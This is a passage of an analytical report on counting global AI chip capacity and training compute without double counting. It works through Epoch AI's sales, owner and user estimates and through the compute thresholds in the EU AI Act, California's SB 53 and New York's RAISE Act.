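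Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of what Google pays by a price per chip, which it builds up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on company statements for Amazon's Trainium chips and on analysts for Huawei's. The Amazon estimates are the least certain. In January 2026, Epoch AI was fairly confident that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, but Amazon reported only 1.4 million in operation by early 2026. Some of the remaining chips may have been awaiting installation. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the difference is about 400,000 H100e.

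Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million for the end of 2025. Most intervals in the sales data run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

Each chip enters the data once, when the vendor books the revenue. Nvidia often sells to server assemblers, such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and resell them, so adding the assemblers' shipments to Nvidia's would count the same chips twice. A separate entry for Nvidia's own cloud service would also double-count, because the service mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back.

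A sold chip may not be running yet, because an assembler first has to build and deliver the server, and the buyer has to install it. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, which it later cut to weeks. Overheating held up many Blackwell systems for months in early 2025, even after buyers had received them. Epoch AI's total also includes retired chips, though sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of it.

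Unsold stock has the opposite effect. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales, which the total excludes. A count of sales should exclude these chips because they will enter the data when Nvidia sells them. Adding the inventory now without removing it later would count them twice.

### Owners: dividing the sales among buyers

The owners dataset assigns each chip in the sales dataset to a company. Epoch AI attributes a chip to whoever controls it, without applying a strict legal test, and counts capacity that a cloud company rents out as belonging to that company. In the example above, A would have 100 chips, B 60 and N 20, and the labs would have none.

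Custom chips are easy to assign, because Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon all its Trainiums until the end of 2025. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For most of 2025, it assigns 21% to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

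Nvidia's "half" has covered different groups of companies over time. Until July 2025, the figure was for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said "hyperscalers" bought slightly over half, and that group also included Meta. Treating the two groups as the same would make the share look stable, even though the original four companies' share had fallen.

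Large customers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d, then, compared with the average price:

chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips for their money. Those extra chips reduce the share of "Other", because Epoch AI calculates that group as whatever remains after it assigns chips to named owners. The owners' chips therefore always add up to total sales and no chip is counted twice, but a mistake about any named owner also changes the size of Other, so that if Microsoft's share is three percentage points too high, Other's is three points too low.

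The "Other" category accounts for roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Smaller cloud companies probably own most of that, but Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. Nvidia's customer categories don't provide one because they overlap. For example, 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support. Private cloud companies own many of those projects, so adding sovereign AI to a figure for small clouds would count the chips in them twice.

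An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's total has to subtract them from the "Other" category, because Nvidia had already sold them, apparently mostly to server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022.

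A list of chip owners would count the same chips twice if it included both a server assembler's purchases and those of the cloud company it supplies. Nvidia's filings report its largest direct customers, which include assemblers that never use the chips. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia attributed 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue to end customers in the United States and Europe. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's "half" already counts chips by final buyer rather than by assembler, which is plausible because direct purchases alone could hardly reach 50%.

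Epoch AI doesn't count every owner's chips at the same stage, so the delay before installation makes some owners look smaller than others. It estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025 but owned 852,000, including chips that were waiting for power. It mostly counts xAI's chips only once they are running, so any that xAI had bought but not yet switched on are in the "Other" category.

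Epoch AI also seems to have confused two units in its CoreWeave estimate. It describes the waiting stock as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals rise by only 23,000 GPUs, from 497,000 to 520,000, and by 71,000 H100e. The 79,000 is probably in H100e, since each of the newer chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Joint ownership matters more for rankings than for the total. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all the chips there to xAI, which is reasonable for a count of who controls compute. Adding a separate row for the investors would count some of those chips twice.

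By this method, the five largest American owners held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The dataset leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says these two companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

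The rule that assigns every TPU to Google will need to change for 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which spoke of supplying one gigawatt during the year, or about 600,000 chips. If a report kept the rule and also listed Anthropic's purchases separately, it would count those chips twice.

### Users: what five developers can run

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts rented chips toward the lab that rents them. For a lab inside a larger company, it counts only the lab's share of the parent's chips, excluding capacity that the parent rents out or uses for other products. It includes idle chips if the lab could use them.

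| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025, millions | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a partly guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The chips in its data centres |
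| Sum | 6.13 | | |

The DeepMind estimate uses the owners dataset as its starting point:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Business customers use DeepMind's models through the cloud, so Epoch AI guesses that these models use 35% of that half, as well as 57% of the other half, or about 46% of Google's total. Leaving out the cloud half would omit those customers' use of DeepMind's models, but including all of it would count the chips that Anthropic rents from Google twice.

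Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of them were running and that 52% of those served Meta's AI lab. Meta used most of the rest to choose advertisements and posts for its social networks. The lab's share comes to 892,000, and Epoch AI adds 91,000 for chips that Meta rented from others. These add up to 983,000 rather than the 996,000 that Epoch AI reports because both parts are medians, and adding medians usually doesn't give the median of the total. The 6.13 million in the table is approximate for the same reason.

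SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because its parent has published how many chips are in its main data centres. Even so, Epoch AI gives 635,000 H100e in its methodology and 615,000 in its launch table. The difference may come from how Epoch AI treated the second part of Colossus 2, which had about a one-in-three chance of being partly in use at the end of the year.

### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI and Anthropic

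OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total power capacity over time. Epoch AI turns the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into chips as follows:

1. It assumes that the figure probably means IT power, but allows a 10% chance that it is the power of whole sites. After further allowances for rounding and error, the median is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.
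2. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia had sold, usually about three months earlier. If Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts each and a million that need 1,000 watts, then 60% of OpenAI's new power went to the first kind.
3. It divides the power for each kind of chip by the watts per chip and converts the result into H100e.

The estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If the 1.9 gigawatts had been the power of whole sites, the estimate would have been just over 1 million.

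OpenAI's spending supports the higher number. A separate estimate, based on reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025, is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The agreement is encouraging because this estimate doesn't use the power figures.

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure. Epoch AI mainly relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It estimates that 52% of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, at about 977. With a 1% adjustment for the uncertain efficiency of Trainium2, the calculation is:

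0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per megawatt

1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The mix of chips affects the estimate less than the power figure does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

The estimate of Anthropic's compute based on power is more believable than the smaller one based on spending, even though its source is a competitor. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo, it had 74% of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have grown fastest late in the year, or paid less for its chips. If it had 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have about 730,000 H100e. But Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held another 200,000. That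 would leave only 60,000 for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents, which seems far too few.

### Models that a cloud company serves

When a cloud company runs a lab's model for the cloud's own customers, it is unclear whose compute that is. In the earlier example, suppose B runs lab L's model on the 10 that it uses itself. B controls the chips and can assign them to other work, but L earns money from them. If B and L both count the 10, the users' total rises from 180 to 190.

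Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which didn't. This choice may change a developer's figure by 10% to 25%. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that including Microsoft's chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's figure, and at most 50%. By September, its high estimate was 25%.

Following each company's own practice avoids counting chips twice, but it makes the two labs look closer together than either uniform rule would:

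| Compute for cloud-served models | OpenAI, millions of H100e | Anthropic, millions of H100e | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's included (Epoch AI's choice) | 1.74 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Both included | Up to 2.18 | 1.19 | Up to 0.99 |
| Both excluded | 1.74 | 1.07 | 0.67 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that cloud providers serving Claude used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI assumed cloud sales of roughly $1 billion in 2025, less than half the amount in Anthropic's later filing. If this compute rises in proportion to sales, its share is about 20%, Anthropic's figure without it is 0.95 million and the difference is 0.79 million. OpenAI is ahead in every case, but its lead could be nearly twice as large as in the standard figures.

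Epoch AI may eventually give cloud-served models their own category. This would be the cleanest solution, because readers could then add that category to either the lab's total or the cloud's, but not both.

### The labs' share of the world total

The labs' figures cover chips that are running, so the world total should too. Epoch AI estimates the number running from how many chips vendors had sold one or two quarters earlier.

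| World total at the end of 2025 | H100e, millions | OpenAI | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 | 9% | 31% |
| Running, with a one-quarter delay | 16 | 11% | 38% |
| Running, with a two-quarter delay | 12 | 15% | 51% |

The 51% is slightly too high, because a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of their chips in operation corresponds to a delay of about two quarters. Using it lowers the estimate for DeepMind to about 1.26 million H100e and for Meta's lab to 0.84 million, which brings the total for the five to 5.6 million, or 47%. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

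Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Vendors had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, so the total was roughly 31 million by the middle of 2026.

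This growth in the stock is easy to confuse with growth in sales. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts that growth at roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock and quarterly sales now happen to grow at similar rates, but applying the sales rate to the stock in 2023 could have produced a large error.

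Epoch AI has no full set of user estimates for 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.93 million H100e, or 18% of the 16 million running. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought their capacity might grow about fourfold during the year. If it did and the world total grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise to about 28%.

Spending is a poor substitute for the missing estimates because the price of compute varies. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 2.3 million H100e. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $40 billion would pay for only 1 million H100e. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, possibly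 at a similar premium, so its capacity has probably grown more slowly than its spending.

The SpaceX deals also show how quickly a chip's owner and user can become different companies. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in the middle of 2026. Anthropic was renting all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, which left SpaceX's own lab with at most 1.1 million. Google was due to start renting another 280,000 in October. Counting all 1.4 million under SpaceX and the rented chips again under Anthropic and Google would count at least 560,000 H100e twice. If Google rented its part to a customer, a third company could list the same chips.

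A lab's share also depends on the unit. Li's 4.6-fold growth is in the number of AI agents that chips could serve at once, which depends heavily on memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity by that measure in mid-2026, but only 50% by peak speed. Most of OpenAI's capacity was in Blackwells by the end of 2025, so its share of the world total would probably be larger measured in agents than in H100e.

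### Phases and names of one site

Some analysts count compute by listing data centres instead of companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiles a dataset of large computing clusters and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which together account for the increase (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6-fold a year).

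The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it is better suited to following the largest clusters than to measuring the total. Scaling it up to estimate the world total would also multiply any duplicates. At 10% coverage, one cluster of 100,000 chips entered twice would add a million chips to the estimate. The coverage figure comes from comparing the clusters with chip production and sales, so undetected duplicates would make the dataset look more complete than it is.

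Clusters often grow in phases, and each phase can look like a new site. Epoch AI's history of the largest data centres lists Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. These are totals for the same site at two dates, so adding them would give 300,000 when the site had only 200,000. Both rows also list Anthropic as the user, although Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 only in May 2026. Taking the user column literally would credit Anthropic with chips that xAI was using at the time.

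Analysts can't always tell whether a new cluster replaces an old one. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s and later built one of 100,000. Epoch AI doesn't know whether Meta expanded or merged the smaller clusters into the larger one, so the three together could contain between 100,000 and 148,000 chips. Reporting that range is safer than choosing one number.

A site can also have several names. The "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle" data centre in Epoch AI's table is the Project Rainier campus in Indiana. Someone compiling a list from both local news and company announcements could easily list it twice, once under each name. Comparing addresses would reveal the duplicate.

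### One data centre in four announcements

A large data centre usually involves a chip maker, a cloud company, a property developer and a lab, and each has reason to announce it. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI, while Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe own or co-own the site. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026. If Nvidia, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI each announced those 590 megawatts, the announcements would add up to almost 2.4 gigawatts.

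Duplicate announcements might give different figures. A developer may quote the power of the whole site, which at Abilene could be about 650 to 1,000 megawatts under Epoch AI's general assumptions about cooling and electrical losses. Oracle might count chips, and OpenAI might announce the final size of the campus instead of what is running. An analyst therefore has to match announcements by location and partners.

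Some announcements describe purchases without naming a site. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* reports that Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business plans to acquire another two million GPUs, less than six months after Amazon announced one million. If Amazon later reports a combined plan of three million, adding all three announcements will give six million. None of these chips belongs in a count of existing compute until Nvidia delivers it.

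Contracts can also be counted twice. Meta disclosed in October 2025 that it had signed $40 billion of cloud computing contracts. Press reports had already described deals with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle worth about $44 billion in total. Epoch AI can't tell how much the two figures overlap, and adding them would give $84 billion for contracts that may be largely the same.

### Requests to several utilities

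Lists of requests for grid connections can include data centres that nobody will build. Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt data centre and hasn't chosen a location. It asks three utilities for 500 megawatts each, planning to accept the best offer and withdraw the other two requests. The three queues add up to 1,500 megawatts, but the developer will build only 500.

The rental rule from the start of this section can't correct this, because the utilities have supplied nothing to one another. The analyst needs to know that the three requests come from the same project, which can be hard to discover because a developer may apply through a different subsidiary in each place. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large electricity users to tell the utility if they are pursuing a substantially similar request that could lead them to withdraw this one. Such disclosures would let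 the analyst group the requests and count the project once.

Without them, an analyst could limit the count to projects that have signed and paid for a connection agreement. This would remove most duplicates but also omit some genuine early-stage projects. The analyst could instead weight each request by its chance of going ahead. If the three locations are equally likely and the developer is certain to build, each request counts as a third of 500 megawatts and the total is correct. The full request is still the right figure for each utility's local planning, because all 500 megawatts could come to its area.

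## Counting the compute behind a trained model under reporting rules

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters. Other developers can start from those parameters when training new models, even after the chips used for the original training have been reassigned. A list of models can therefore count the same operations several times, even if a list of chips counts each chip once.

Developers build new models from old ones in several ways. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new and usually narrower data. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text or other material that an existing model produced.

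### One base model and three modified copies

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and firms A, B and C each fine-tune a copy with another 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cumulative training compute is all the computation that went into a model, whoever performed it.

| Model, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP | Inherited | Added | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 20 | 20 |
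| Firm A's | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Firm B's | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Firm C's | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Sum | 60 | 23 | 83 |

The four cumulative figures sum to 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed only 2.3 × 10²⁵, because the sum counts the base run three extra times. Subtracting the compute each model inherits from another model on the list removes the extra counts.

The overlap can be much larger than with money, because any number of firms can copy a model, while a foundation can give away a dollar only once. If 300 firms fine-tuned the base model in the same way, the cumulative figures would total about 20 times the operations performed.

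The cumulative figure is better for judging capability. Firm A's model benefits from the whole base run, so 2.1 × 10²⁵ indicates its likely ability much better than 1 × 10²⁴ does. The added compute is the correct figure for resources such as chip time or electricity, and it is 1 × 10²⁴ for firm A and 2.3 × 10²⁵ for all four developers. The sum of the cumulative figures, 8.3 × 10²⁵, measures neither, since four similar models are not equivalent to one model with four times the training.

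The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate these figures. One starts from the chips, like the earlier calculation of a cluster's yearly operations. The other starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training a model with 220 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed would need about 59 days to do this. Each firm's fine-tuning would take the same cluster about three days.

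### What the European rule counts

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider, normally the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

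As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The exceptions affect what happens when an analyst adds models together:

| Compute used for | In the cumulative figure? | Effect on a sum of models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Every model built from the result repeats it |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Every model trained on the data repeats it |
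| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | No model includes it |
| Training models that the provider then merges | Yes | The merged model repeats it |
| Training the teacher for distillation | No | Only the teacher's own figure includes it |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No | The model they help leaves it out |
| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments | No | No model includes it |

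Providers count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a provider spends 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating a private data set and trains three models on it, the models' cumulative figures together include 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for data that were generated once. If the provider publishes the data, the figures include none of that compute. The Commission excludes it because published synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. As a result, publishing the data would lower the total for a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other training compute from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold.

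Leaving the teacher model's training out of the student model's total avoids double counting but makes the total a weaker guide to the student's capability. A student might use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training and 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for generating private data with the teacher. Its total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the 10²⁵ threshold, even if training the teacher used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the student is nearly as capable. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

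The guidelines do not specify how to count the compute behind a merged model. Suppose two firms each add 5 × 10²³ FLOP to copies of a base model that took 6 × 10²⁴, and a third firm merges the results. Adding the cumulative figures of the two models gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Counting the shared base once gives 7 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The lower figure fits the Act better, because the threshold applies to the computation used to train the model, and the base model was trained only once.

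A provider's updates to its own model are simpler to count because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. If successive releases have cumulative totals of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.2 × 10²⁵, the model's total is 3.2 × 10²⁵. Adding the three totals would count the earlier compute more than once and give 7.7 × 10²⁵.

The Act also uses a narrower measure of compute, so one model can have two correct figures under the same law. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which leaves out the generation of synthetic data. It uses this measure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP.

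Estimates may be up to 30% off. For the base model in the example, that is 6 × 10²⁴ in either direction, six times what each firm added. If the base developer estimated 2.3 × 10²⁵ and firm A estimated its own model's total at 1.9 × 10²⁵, both would be within the margin, but subtracting the first from the second would give a negative figure for the compute firm A added. An analyst therefore has to get the added compute directly from the firm that added it.

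The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems. The amendments didn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The threshold may change. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted it updated and that tens of models would probably cross it within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change.

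### The one-third test for modified models

A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the base model in the example, a third is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each firm added only 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only the base developer has to notify the Commission, so the notified total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total omits 13% of the operations performed, a much smaller error than the one produced by adding the four cumulative figures.

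If firm A had instead added 7 × 10²⁴, it would have to send its own notification, including the amount of compute that triggered the duty, which for a modifier is presumably the 7 × 10²⁴ it added. The amounts in the two notifications would then add up to 2.7 × 10²⁵, the correct total for the two models. If firm A reported its cumulative figure instead, the total would be 4.7 × 10²⁵.

The Commission chose a relative test because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The drawback is that the allowance grows with the original model's training compute. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a firm could add almost 10²⁶ FLOP without reaching the limit, even though that is nearly ten times the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for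 a new model.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A firm that adds 5 × 10²⁴ to the example's base model would therefore become a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate the base model's compute.

Several modifications in a row can also add more than a third to the base model's compute without any one of them meeting the test. If three firms each add 5 × 10²⁴ to the previous firm's version, the last version has used 75% more compute than the base, but no firm has added a third. A model can also cross the threshold without a notification. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ and another firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the developer stayed below 10²⁵ and the modifier added only 31%. Because the test is only indicative,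 the Commission could still decide that the modifier is a provider.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

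The main duties fall on large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

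Including affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it can also count the same money twice. If a developer has revenue of $300 million and its sister company has $250 million, of which $100 million came from the developer, their revenues add up to $550 million, which is over the limit. Consolidation removes the sales between them and leaves $450 million, which is under it. Whether the developer counts as large then depends on whether "gross revenues" include sales inside the group.

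New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of them. The amended law drops the cost test and the distillation rule, and uses California's $500 million revenue test. The original would have covered a student model trained with 10²⁵ operations if it was distilled from a covered model, but the amended law does not.

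New York still differs in some ways. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's text of the amended law, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Neither document has to include how much compute was used, so the filings can show which companies are covered but not how many operations they performed.

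The New York text is less clear about firms that modify another company's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If a firm adds 10²⁴ operations to another company's model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶, the result is still a frontier model, but the firm itself has used only 1% of the threshold. The firm probably isn't a frontier developer, though the text counts the original run towards the threshold.

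An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a simpler rule. Its treatment of fine-tuned models depended on the compute used for the fine-tuning itself, starting at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Those compute figures could be added together without counting the base model's compute again.

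### When the developer, host and modifier are different firms

A developer may train a model on a cloud company's chips and let a third firm modify it. Current laws put the main duty on the developer:

| Rule | Developer | Cloud host | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notifies above 10²⁵ FLOP if it puts the model on the EU market | No duty for hosting alone | Notifies if the original model poses systemic risk and the modification passes the one-third test |
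| New York's RAISE Act | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | No duty for hosting alone | Probably covered only if its own compute exceeds 10²⁶ |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Reported training above 10²⁶ operations | Reported large clusters | Reported if its own training qualified |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. In the EU, a developer that uploads its model to another company's website remains the provider. A company that pays another to develop a model and then sells it under its own name is also the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

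Under these rules, one party normally reports each training run, which avoids the double counting that arises when a chip's owner and its user both list it. Some cases are still unclear, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The developer may keep control of the parameters, and the Commission thinks this may be important in deciding which of them made the modification. The compute should go into the developer's total or the customer's, but not both.

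If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that firm becomes the model's provider. It may then have to estimate the compute of a training run it had no part in.

### Cluster reports under the 2023 executive order

The United States briefly required reports on hardware as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for machines joined by fast connections in one data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

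The order didn't specify a numerical precision, so its threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or about 100,000 at 16-bit speed. Two companies might also have reported the same cluster, for example if one developed it and another acquired it. Officials could have found such duplicates because the reports had to include locations. Duplicates are harder to find in reports on models.

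The order set its threshold for reporting clusters as a computing speed and its threshold for reporting models as a total number of operations, 10²⁶. A cluster at the first threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 29 days to train a model at the second. If the cluster's owner reported it and a developer reported the model trained on it, both reports would describe the same machines, so the two could not be added together.

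### From model thresholds to national compute

A government can't reliably estimate a minimum for its country's compute use by counting models above a threshold unless it knows which models share a base. Ten models above 10²⁶ operations would imply a total of at least 10²⁷ if each were trained separately. But if nine of them are modified versions of the tenth, which took 1.1 × 10²⁶, and each modification added 10²⁴, the total is only 1.19 × 10²⁶.

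These figures leave out most compute use, including training smaller models, running most research experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e of capacity at the end of 2025, which could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. That is enough for 430 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, so four such runs would use about 1% of the capacity.

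Whether the laws apply also depends on where companies offer or operate their models, not just where they train them. A company that trains a model only in Texas and sells it in France, California and New York may have duties under all three laws. Adding up the training compute of the models covered in each place would then count the same training three times.

Cumulative figures also combine compute from different years. If a developer uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁵ more in 2026, the model's cumulative figure at the end of 2026 is 2 × 10²⁶, but only a quarter of that compute was used in 2026. An estimate of a country's annual compute use has to start from the chip-hours that data centres in the country supplied during the year.

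## Records and calculations that let overlaps be removed

Money and compute need separate accounts, but the same seven steps remove the overlaps from both:

1. Fix the question, the perimeter, the date or period, and the unit. "Grants paid for AI safety work in 2025, in US dollars" is specific enough to begin with, and so is "H100e that five named developers could use on 31 December 2025".
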